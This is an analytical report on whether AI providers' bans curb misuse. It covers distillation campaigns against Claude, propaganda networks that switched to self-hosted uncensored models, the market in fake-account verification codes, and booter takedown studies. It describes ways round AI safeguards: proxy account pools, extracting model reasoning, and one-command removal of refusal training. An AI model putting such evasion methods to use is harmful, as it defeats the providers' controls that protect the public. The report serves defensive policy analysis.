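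The copier also chooses how many accounts to use. A company that wants a million answers can get them from 500 accounts or 50,000, depending on which is cheaper and less likely to attract attention. But the number of answers it needs depends on the model it is training, so a provider should measure how many answers the copier gets to know whether it is hindering the copying.

The number of exchanges is also an imperfect measure, because some exchanges are much more useful to copiers than others. Copiers especially want Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem before it answers. A thousand exchanges that include this reasoning may teach a model more than ten thousand short answers. The improvement in the copier's model would be a better measure, but outsiders can't easily separate the effect of Claude's answers from the effect of the model's other training.

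The February and Alibaba campaigns together used about 49,000 accounts, less than 0.5% of the number Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic said in October that proxy networks control hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

### What happened after Anthropic named the companies

The Alibaba campaign began two months after the February accusations. By then Anthropic had shared technical indicators with other AI companies and tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. The White House had promised to act against distillation only weeks earlier, which is why Anthropic's letter called the campaign "brazen", according to Lawfare. These measures didn't stop another company from obtaining more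 from Claude through about as many accounts.

Alibaba was not among the three companies Anthropic accused in February, so its campaign can't show whether those three had stopped. The publicity may still have deterred other companies, and without it Alibaba might have started sooner or taken more.

The September report is better evidence because it covers some of the same companies before and after Anthropic named them. According to Infobae, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, compared with 3.4 million in February's report. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February figure. MiniMax was also on the September list, which had grown to seven companies.

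Better detection could explain part of the increase, and Anthropic did not give the length of the earlier campaigns. The methods had also changed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and using the answers as training data. These conversations were presumably harder to distinguish from ordinary use than the repetitive requests Anthropic had described in February. The companies may have changed their methods because of the exposure, but DeepSeek and Moonshot also had a simpler reason, which was that Claude's answers could make their own products look better.

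Alibaba seems to have continued too. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to it between May and July, which overlaps with the period in the letter, so the two totals can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter dated from May or later, the new total includes at least 122 million others. If those came after 5 June, they averaged about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. The alternative is that Anthropic had missed most of Alibaba's earlier traffic when it wrote to the senators. Either way, the letter's total was a poor measure of how much Alibaba was taking.

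Being named publicly can hurt a large company more than losing its accounts. Alibaba's US-traded shares fell by more than 3% on the day the press reported the letter, and two senators were planning an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies caught doing this. But shares can recover, and the threat of sanctions doesn't deter an unidentified hacking group.

### Hackers who keep spare accounts

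Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that state-backed hackers and criminals, like AI companies, were looking for steady supplies of disposable accounts. Some used software that opens accounts automatically and gets past the tests meant to block it. Others abused free trials, so the AI provider in effect paid for part of the operation.

A China-linked group that had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia pooled accounts from several AI companies. If one company bans an account, the group can keep using its accounts with the others.

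A hacker may need only a small supply of accounts, because a few hundred good answers may be enough to break into an organisation, whereas a company training a model needs millions. Measures that make mass copying unprofitable could therefore have little effect on hacking.

### The price of a new account

A banned user has to pay for a new account and loses whatever they miss out on while setting it up. Many websites require anyone opening an account to enter a code sent by text message to their phone. Vendors receive these codes on "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards, and sell the codes to anyone who wants fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index measures this part of the price of a new account by tracking what vendors charge for codes for more than 500 online services.

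A code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. These are averages across services, and COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among those covered.

Codes for 25,000 accounts would cost $6,500 at the American price and about $123,000 at the Japanese price. Spread over the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba letter, that is between about a fiftieth of a cent and less than half a cent per exchange. This is a negligible expense for a company that can afford to train a leading AI model.

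A working account costs more than the code used to verify it. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor, but over 90% with another. At the 21% rate, buyers who had to pay for failed attempts would spend an average of $1.24 on 26-cent codes for each verified account. Buyers also need email addresses, internet connections that don't look suspicious and, for paid accounts, a way to pay. Anthropic says the proxy networks use stolen payment methods, which passes some of the cost on to other people.

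Accounts that a service already trusts can be much more expensive. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sold established Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. At €300 each, 25,000 Claude accounts would cost €7.5 million, or about €0.26 for each of Alibaba's exchanges. That price might deter a proxy network with thin margins, though perhaps not Alibaba.

How much time a network loses depends on how the provider carries out its bans. Suppose a network runs 20,000 accounts, each of which makes 25 exchanges a day. The provider bans 1,000 accounts a day, and the network replaces each one within an hour. After 30 days the provider has banned 30,000 accounts, but the network has lost only about 31,000 exchanges out of 15 million and spent $7,800 on new codes. If the provider instead waits until it has identified the whole network, bans all 20,000 accounts in one morning,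 and the network needs a week to rebuild, the network loses 3.5 million exchanges. The second approach produces a third fewer bans, but the network loses more than 100 times as many exchanges.

Waiting also lets the network keep collecting answers. And waiting works only if the provider has found all the accounts. If the network had 10,000 others that the provider didn't know about, it could move its most valuable requests to those the same day.

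### Identity checks

A provider can raise the price of an account by asking for proof of identity. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. A code in Japan costs 19 times as much as one in the United States, which suggests that such rules can raise prices considerably. However, a buyer can usually choose the country, so Japan's rules do little to protect a website that also accepts British phone numbers, which cost ten cents each.

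Even Japanese prices may be too low to stop a company. Infobae reports that the 5,380 accounts Moonshot used were mostly in Singapore and Japan. If Moonshot or its supplier had bought a Japanese code for every account, it would have paid about $26,500.

Checking identity documents would be a bigger obstacle than sending a text message, but fraudsters can also buy accounts that have already passed such a check. DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop selling TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name verification. The provider would then have a document on file for a person who had sold the account or never knew about it.

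According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, only to create a first API key. If there is only one check, this is a sensible place for it, because software that sends requests in bulk normally needs a key. But a romance scammer whose ChatGPT account is banned can open another without buying even a 26-cent verification code.

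Stricter checks mostly burden honest users, because there are far more of them. If a provider gains 10 million honest users a month and a document check causes 2% of them to fail or give up, it turns away 200,000 people every month. If the same check adds $50 to the price of a fake account, a network of 25,000 accounts would cost another $1.25 million. That is a lot of money for most criminals, but the honest users turned away would include some who have no passport and others who have good reason not to give an AI company a copy. The provider would also hold millions of identity documents that hackers could steal.

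A provider could require identification only from heavy users, which would spare most people. Zhipu's accounts averaged about 280 exchanges a day, and Alibaba's averaged around 860 on its busiest day, when more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges. A threshold of 200 exchanges a day would have caught many of these accounts but missed nearly all of Moonshot's, which averaged fewer than six.

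The copiers could also adapt by spreading their requests over more accounts. To keep each account under 200 requests a day, Zhipu would have needed about 385 accounts instead of 273. Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 on its busiest day, and the codes for the extra 11,500 would have cost about $3,000 at American prices. A limit on each account therefore works well only if new accounts are expensive, and making them expensive again raises the problem of checking everyone at registration.

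Governments can act against vendors to raise the price of the phone numbers used to register accounts, without involving the AI companies' users. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors stopped offering Russian phone numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Limiting what an account can obtain

Making accounts less useful raises the copier's cost per exchange, just as making them more expensive does. If an account costs 26 cents and obtains 1,150 exchanges before it stops working, raising its price to $4.93 would multiply the cost of each exchange by 19. Stopping the account after about 60 exchanges would have the same effect. The provider could do this by detecting the account faster or by refusing to give it what the copier wants.

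In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said in October that, according to early evidence, new methods had cut the amount of data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning. On some days the amount they extracted was too small to measure.

Anthropic closed tens of thousands of accounts, some in under two hours, but bans were only part of its response. It also added a classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, stopped new accounts from editing what Claude had written earlier in a conversation, and set stricter usage limits for people who kept trying. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the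 company turned away significant revenue from the distillers, which makes it more credible that the restrictions affected paying customers.

This figure is much more informative than the number of accounts closed, because it measures what the copiers were trying to obtain. The defense also affects legitimate users. Some honest developers had to update their software, and Anthropic estimates that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. That could still mean several hundred refusals per million legitimate requests, and users may be charged for them.

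The reduction also applies only to extraction that Anthropic can detect on its own platform, and distillers spread their requests across Anthropic's service, other companies' clouds and other AI providers. Anthropic said it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. Answers are still useful for training even without the reasoning.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing its GLM-5.3 model, found that the safeguards were spoiling its results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American lab. It then released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which the US government's AI testing centre rated the most capable at hacking of any released so far. The safeguards on Fable 5 worked, but Zhipu could get enough from other models to build GLM-5.3 anyway.

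## Influence operations that used other models

Zhipu could work around Claude's safeguards because other models were good enough for its purpose. Propagandists often need less from a model, since much of their work is ordinary writing. Operators in China and Russia have run influence operations without the American models they first turned to. Public sources don't show that a ban caused either switch, but they give some idea of how much the operators lost by switching.

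### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The user already had a plan. Operators would post negative comments about Takaichi, email complaints to politicians while posing as foreign residents, stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs, accuse her of far-right leanings, and spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

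ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October the same user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead with five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. The refusal therefore delayed them by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since nobody outside the operation knows when they had meant to start.

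It is unclear what the operators used instead of ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found cartoons mocking Takaichi on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. One account had posted five, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models don't appear to have made them. In other status reports, the user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was about the province's influence work in general. The operators may not have needed a substitute for the planning, because the user had written the outline before asking ChatGPT.

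The campaign reached almost nobody. The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI then found in a small number of posts on X, Pixiv and the blogging site Blogspot. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reactions, the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. In November the operators seem to have replaced the hashtag with one in more idiomatic Japanese. ChatGPT could probably have corrected the first version in seconds, so going without it may have made the campaign a little clumsier, though better Japanese would not have helped much when so few people were reading the posts.

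Social media companies may have done more than OpenAI to limit the campaign. According to the user, the companies removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. Because of those removals, OpenAI's investigators could also have missed posts that had reached more people.

A Russian case in the same publication also suggests that text quality was not the main obstacle. An operator linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on the messaging service Telegram, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. Because the same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, the difference in reach must have come mostly from the accounts. With a somewhat worse model, the operators would have lost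 little reach as long as they kept the large account.

### What OpenAI learned by leaving the account open

The campaign had started before OpenAI banned the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, so the case is evidence of what happened after a refusal. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, in mid-October, the operators would presumably have gone ahead in the same way, and OpenAI would not have seen the status report that led it to the hashtag.

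In other reports, the user described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The user claimed that a single province had 300 operators and mentioned similar teams elsewhere. By the user's figures, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

Some of the programme's other tactics may have done more harm than its posts. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, and others who filed thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo, who criticised the government on X. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. These tactics did not require ChatGPT, which the user mainly used to edit the reports. The ban ended that use, but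 it also cut off OpenAI's best source of information about the programme.

### CopyCop's own server

CopyCop is a Russian network of websites that mostly pose as local news outlets in Western countries. According to the security company Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

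The sites carry real news that an AI model has rewritten with a pro-Russian slant, along with a smaller number of invented stories. In one, a forged document appeared to show that Ukraine's president was using American aid to pay journalists to attack Donald Trump. The rewritten news makes a site look like a working newspaper, so readers are more likely to believe the invented stories.

In September 2023 one site in the network, DC Weekly, was using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. By 2025 CopyCop was very likely running modified versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on its own servers. The evidence includes an interview with French television in which Dougan showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In March 2025 a web address linked to him displayed the login page of another program for using such models. At a meeting in Moscow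 that January, he also spoke about an "uncensored" Llama model, meaning one modified to remove its training to refuse harmful requests, and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

Recorded Future used these clues and the text on the sites to identify two likely models, both small enough to run on a good home computer. It is less certain which model the operation chose than that it switched models.

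According to the U.S. Treasury, the GRU paid for the new arrangement, in which the Center for Geopolitical Expertise built a server for the AI tools to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its activity. The expectation of enforcement seems to have influenced this design, though the Treasury was describing web-hosting companies, not AI model providers.

No public source shows that a ban caused the move. Dougan has said he was dissatisfied with Western models, which he considered biased against Russia. The Washington Post, quoted on the blog Joe.My.God. (2024), reported that some GRU payments came after his sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems in spring 2024. Closed accounts could explain that trouble, but so could refused requests or restrictions on users in Russia.

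Dougan doesn't seem to have been satisfied with the substitute either. He had been using the new server for months when he told the Moscow meeting that "right now there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He wanted models trained from a Russian perspective, and removing Llama's refusals had not given it that perspective.

### Whether CopyCop's articles got worse

CopyCop's sites have published model replies by mistake. In February 2025 an article on a site posing as a Houston newspaper included a model-generated notice that the model could not visit websites and would rewrite the text from what it knew up to January 2023. Elsewhere, the published text included a model-generated request for more context because the supplied text was unclear. Recorded Future attributes such errors partly to the uncensored models, because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse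 at following instructions.

It is plausible that the substitute model was worse, but DC Weekly had published the same kind of mistake when it used OpenAI's model. One article ended with a note that its tone was critical of American support for the war in Ukraine, and another with a disclaimer naming the OpenAI model that had written it. The operators were evidently not checking their articles before the move either. To show that the substitute was worse, researchers would have to compare the number of mistakes per thousand articles before and after the move. Even if the rate rose, the operators might have been rushing out more articles or using fewer people.

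The 2023 model is also a weak baseline. DC Weekly was using what its disclaimer called GPT-3, while Llama 3 came out in 2024. The operators may have lost little or no quality by switching from an older closed model to a newer open-weight one, though they gave up the chance to use the better models OpenAI released later.

The mistakes did help people investigate CopyCop. The date in the Houston article was one of the clues to which model was used, and leftover instructions had earlier shown how DC Weekly chose and slanted its articles. If a worse model leaves more of these traces, pushing operators towards one could help investigators even if readers never notice the difference.

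### CopyCop's reach after the move

CopyCop kept growing in 2025. By September it had set up over 300 websites that year, including at least 141 posing as French media, and had started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. But the number of websites measures influence as poorly as the number of bans does. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had published stories CopyCop had made up or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news and were apparently being held in reserve.

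CopyCop's reach is better evidence. Recorded Future wrote that its stories routinely reached Categories 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale, and that earlier ones had reached Category 5. The Sun Journal reported that in the months after the network restarted with its new server, it produced some of the most viral Russian disinformation about Kamala Harris, then running for US president. One example was a fake recording in which Barack Obama seemed to imply that Democrats had ordered the attempt to kill Trump.

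CopyCop replaced only the part of its operation that supplied filler for its websites, and it kept its forgers, influencers and funding. A text model can't produce a fake recording on its own, and the network's stories spread mainly because pro-Russian influencers shared them. Llama 3 could therefore have filled that role without being as good as what it replaced.

### What AI was worth to DC Weekly

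DC Weekly gives a rare measure of what access to an AI model adds to propaganda, because researchers could compare the site before and after it adopted one. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded almost every article the site had published and analysed 22,889 of them, from April to November 2023, in *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025).

Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. From then on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One of the first rewritten articles carried the disclaimer about GPT-3.

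The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day. It had slowed down in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The range of topics also widened. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, which is higher when the content is spread more evenly over the topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. AI probably let the operators use more sources, since they could now translate Russian state media and add their own slant to mainstream reports from Fox News. They also had the AI score possible articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

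To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults. They took ten articles on the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and asked people who had read an article how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree than people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been chance. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

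So the model made the site more productive without making its individual articles more convincing. The older articles were a demanding comparison, because DC Weekly had copied them from human writers at established outlets. Matching them with reworded text was still useful, since copied articles are easier to expose with a web search.

The study is limited evidence of what a ban would do. It covers one site, and the operators may have changed other things in September 2023, such as the number of people working on the site. It also measured the effect on people who were given an article to read, but a site can publish 2.4 times as many articles without gaining any readers.

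With those cautions, the result also gives an estimate of the most output a ban could have prevented. If DC Weekly had lost its model and found no other, it could have gone back to copying, and its output would have fallen from 2.4 times the old level to the old level, a drop of 58%. The number of invented stories, which did most of the harm, might not have dropped at all, because people had carefully written those. One of them claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it.

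### Displacement as a matter of degree

A banned operator who switches models may still lose something. The loss depends on what the substitute costs, how much worse it performs, and whether the difference matters for the task.

A hypothetical fake newspaper publishes 240 articles a day with a chatbot, up from 100 when its operators copied articles. After the provider bans them, the operators go back to copying for the two weeks they need to set up an open-weight model. They publish 140 fewer articles a day during that time, or 1,960 fewer in total. The new model garbles 5% of its articles, which the operators discard, so output recovers to 228 a day. From then on, the ban reduces output by 12 articles a day, less than a tenth of the 140 a day it would have prevented if the operators had no substitute.

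The result is different for a harder task. Suppose a hacker breaks into five of every 50 organisations he attacks with the best closed model, but only one of every 50 with an open-weight model. If he can't get back to the closed model, the ban prevents four of every five break-ins, even if he switches to the open-weight model the same evening. A provider that knew only that both users had switched models would treat the two bans as equal failures.

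For banned operators, switching to another company's service is usually the easiest option, since it takes little more than a new registration. The new provider may also detect the misuse, but it starts without the first provider's records unless the two share them. Operators can also divide their work between companies, as "Stop News" did when it used ChatGPT for scripts and another service for video.

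Some companies sell uncensored models. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. At that price, feeding it a thousand 1,000-word news articles would cost about 25 cents, plus the charge for the rewritten text. Venice.ai also resells mainstream models, including Claude and Gemini. Someone Anthropic has banned might be able to use Claude again through a reseller like this, unless the reseller did its own checks.

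Running a model on one's own hardware takes more effort, but no provider can intervene. The most common size of uncensored model has about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and its files take up about 16 gigabytes. It fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. CopyCop could have afforded one without money from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, though that money presumably helped with its other expenses.

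### The supply of uncensored models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (folders of model files) on Hugging Face with models that people had probably modified to weaken their safeguards. Many of the repositories hold the same model in a different format. Some of the models may not be meant for anything harmful, since the search terms included "roleplay". The repositories had at least 43 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38 million of a single popular Qwen model. One person may download a model many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of users.

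Sokhansanj then gave 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones 50 unsafe requests on topics such as phishing, election disinformation and evading regulations. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

A high compliance rate shows only that a model rarely refuses. The malware it writes may not work. Sokhansanj nevertheless concluded that removing safeguards reduces a model's ability only slightly. The modified models returned errors or nonsense in about 3% of cases, and the unmodified ones never did. A fraudster talking with a victim can easily tolerate that rate, because he can ask the model again. A site that publishes 200 unchecked articles a day would publish about six bad ones, roughly the sort of failure that exposed CopyCop.

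Removing the safeguards has also become easier. It used to require some knowledge of how models work internally. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that in November 2025 a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command, and that the number of newly modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Most people don't need the tool, because they can download a model that someone else has modified.

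Dougan seems to have used common tools. One of the two models Recorded Future suspects he used belongs to the Dolphin family. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Dolphin models power 30% of them, and the instructions for 43% mention Ollama, the program in Dougan's script. A quarter of the applications were openly malicious.

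Websites that host such models can delete them, but counting deletions would have the same weakness as counting bans. Other users had repackaged each modified model 2.4 times on average, often on separate accounts. One account that had posted 936 repackaged models has disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies still circulate. Deleting the few largest accounts might still inconvenience newcomers, since three of them had produced 52% of the repackaged versions, but it would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

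### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones, compared with about a year in the 2025 data. A ban from a closed model sets someone back by roughly this lag, provided they can run the largest open-weight models. If the lag is six months, a task that only the best closed model can do in December will be possible on an open-weight model by June.

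A six-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it well. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software and criminals can't access it, the software's makers have six months to use it first. The delay has not helped against the use of models to rewrite news since at least 2024.

The gap is wider for people who can only run models that fit on one graphics card. A lone fraudster would have to rent hardware to run the largest models, and the rental company might ask questions or close the account.

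### Futile bans or weaker tools

People who consider bans futile can point out that the Chinese campaign started within two weeks of ChatGPT's refusal, and that CopyCop expanded into new countries and languages on a model it ran itself. In their view, a ban mostly moves misuse to models that nobody monitors. Evidence of what people do with such models is largely anecdotal, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). One example is a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" model to research how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower. If that person had asked a closed model, the provider could have alerted the police.

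The argument is persuasive for state propaganda, but both operations had government backing and plenty of staff. They were also discovered because they kept going. A small group that gave up when it lost access would leave no trace for OpenAI or Recorded Future to find. We therefore can't tell from these cases how many operators stop, just as we can't tell from Tumbler Ridge how many banned people come back.

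The opposing view is that bans are worthwhile even if nobody stops, because they push misusers towards weaker tools. Dougan's complaints about the models available to him support this view, as do the clumsy first hashtag and perhaps the garbled articles. An operator with his own server also has to maintain it and replace the model himself to keep up, whereas ChatGPT's users get improvements automatically. This extra work could discourage someone running a scam alone in the evenings.

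For propaganda, however, the weaker tool's shortcomings hardly seem to matter. Wack and colleagues found that adopting AI left persuasiveness unchanged, so switching to a slightly worse model should make little difference to it. Output might fall, but CopyCop already had more websites than it was using. Hackers probably have more to lose from a ban, because a small loss of ability can make an attack fail.

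The two views can both be right about different users of the same service. If a user can easily download a good substitute, the provider may gain more by refusing the request, watching the account for a while and warning the targets, as long as the user gets nothing harmful in the meantime. Closing the account quickly matters more when the provider's model is months ahead of any alternative.

### Testing for displacement from outside

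Outsiders could measure displacement in some cases if providers published the date of each ban. Propaganda has to appear in public, so researchers can collect it and look for changes, as Wack and colleagues did to study DC Weekly's adoption of AI. After a ban, they would look for the opposite changes, such as fewer articles a day, a narrower range of topics or a return to copying, or for a burst of garbled text as the operators switched models. The length of the decline would show how long the operators took to find a substitute, and the extent of the recovery would show how good the substitute was.

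Suppose a network publishes 200 articles a day before a ban, 80 a day for the next ten days and 190 a day after that. If nothing else changed, the ban prevented 1,200 articles while the network was switching to another model, and 10 a day after that. Comparing it with similar networks that had not been banned would help rule out other causes, such as an election or a holiday.

The method wouldn't work for fraud or hacking, where most of the activity is hidden. It would also miss the Chinese user, who mainly used ChatGPT to edit internal reports. But it would work well for fake newspapers, because OpenAI already publishes the names of many of the sites it investigates. OpenAI would only have to add the date it closed the accounts.

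## Police takedowns of attack-for-hire websites, where the after-effects were measured

Researchers have compared harm before and after police action against booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a computer with so much traffic that it drops offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Some are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. The attacks typically last five to ten minutes and often can't bring down a major website, but they can cut off a home internet connection or an unprotected server. Running a booter is illegal in most countries, although operators often claim to sell tools for testing a server's resilience.

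### How outsiders count the attacks

Many booters use a technique called reflection, in which they send small requests to badly configured machines around the internet and forge the return address so that the machines send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at the University of Cambridge run decoys that look like these machines, with a median of 65 since 2014, according to Collier and colleagues' conference slides. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy records the victim's address and stops replying, so it adds little to the attack.

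The decoys work without help from the police or the booters, but they miss many attacks. The researchers checked them against partial logs from Webstresser, once the largest booter. The decoys recorded 97% of the attacks that used any of three common methods, but only a third of Webstresser's reflected attacks overall. They are therefore better at showing trends than totals, as long as booters don't change methods at the same time as the police act.

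Most booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers. They have a reason to exaggerate, but if a booter always doubled its figures, the percentage change would still be correct.

### Court cases, takedowns and advertisements

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used the decoys to compare several kinds of intervention. Police can't randomly assign website seizures to some places and not others, so the researchers used an interrupted time series, which uses data from other times to estimate what would have happened without an event. Their model of weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 allowed for growth of about 1% a week, the time of year, and Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. The estimated effect of an event is the difference between the number of attacks the model predicted and the number recorded.

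The prediction matters because attacks were increasing. If there were 100,000 attacks a week before a takedown and the model predicts 110,000 ten weeks later, a recorded 75,000 counts as a fall of 32% from the prediction, rather than 25% from the level before the takedown.

In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 domains, the web addresses where customers find booters. Only seven booters went offline, because the other domains were duplicates or belonged to booters that weren't running. Attacks were 32% below the predicted level for ten weeks. They were 49% below it in the United States but not clearly below it in France, perhaps because French speakers used different booters.

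The seizure of Webstresser in April 2018 had a weaker effect, reducing attacks by 21% for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which the researchers attributed to reprisals against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

Two other interventions worked without any website being seized. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised, after its owner spoke to an FBI agent. Attacks were 30% below the prediction for 13 weeks. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Only people in Britain saw them, so the researchers could compare Britain with the United States.

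Attacks grew in both countries during 2017, with a slope of 3.2 index points in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. If the ratio of British to American growth had stayed the same as in 2017, the British slope would have been about 4.1. British attacks started growing again within a few months of the campaign's end. The campaign cost the NCA only a few thousand pounds. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

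### Doubts about the 2018 estimate

The researchers found the effects by looking for periods when attacks fell well below the number their model predicted, then matching those periods to events. They acknowledge that this makes it easy to credit the police with a drop that had another cause.

Attacks had already been 40% below the same model's prediction for the eight weeks before the December 2018 takedown. The researchers link that drop to other disruptions and to the sentencing of the people who wrote Mirai, a program used for very large attacks. The declines before and after the takedown could therefore be a single slump of 18 weeks that began before the FBI acted. The booters' own counters are some evidence against this, because they also dropped sharply after the takedown, which closed two of the three largest booters.

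*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same takedown using traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Traffic to the machines that booters use for reflection fell steeply, in one case to less than a quarter of its earlier level. But the researchers found no significant fall in the attack traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems attacked.

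The two studies used different methods to estimate how many attacks would have happened without the takedown. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizure with the same period after it, without adjusting for the season. That comparison could hide a real effect if attacks normally rise at Christmas, and it would find little change if attacks had already fallen in the autumn. Even with good data, the estimated effect of a takedown can range from a one-third reduction in attacks to none, depending on the baseline.

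### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

The next large operation, on 14 December 2022, was more ambitious. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

They applied the same type of model to four datasets from July 2021 to June 2023: the Cambridge decoys, a separate network of decoys called AmpPot, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the booters' own counters. The Netscout figures in the table below cover only attacks over UDP, the internet protocol that reflection exploits. The percentages are differences from the model's prediction, converted from the study's regression results, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

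| Data | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | December 2022 wave | May 2023 wave | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27% (n.s.) | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33% (n.s.) | +24% (n.s.) |
| Netscout | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3% (n.s.) | −18% |
| Booters' counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | 0% (n.s.) | −9% (n.s.) |

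Vu and colleagues summarise the effect of the first wave as a fall of 20–40% that lasted at most about six weeks. The individual estimates are imprecise. For the Cambridge decoys, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% fall to a 62% fall.

In the last column of the table, two of the four datasets show a drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, about as large as the one around the takedown a year later. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the takedown's effect.

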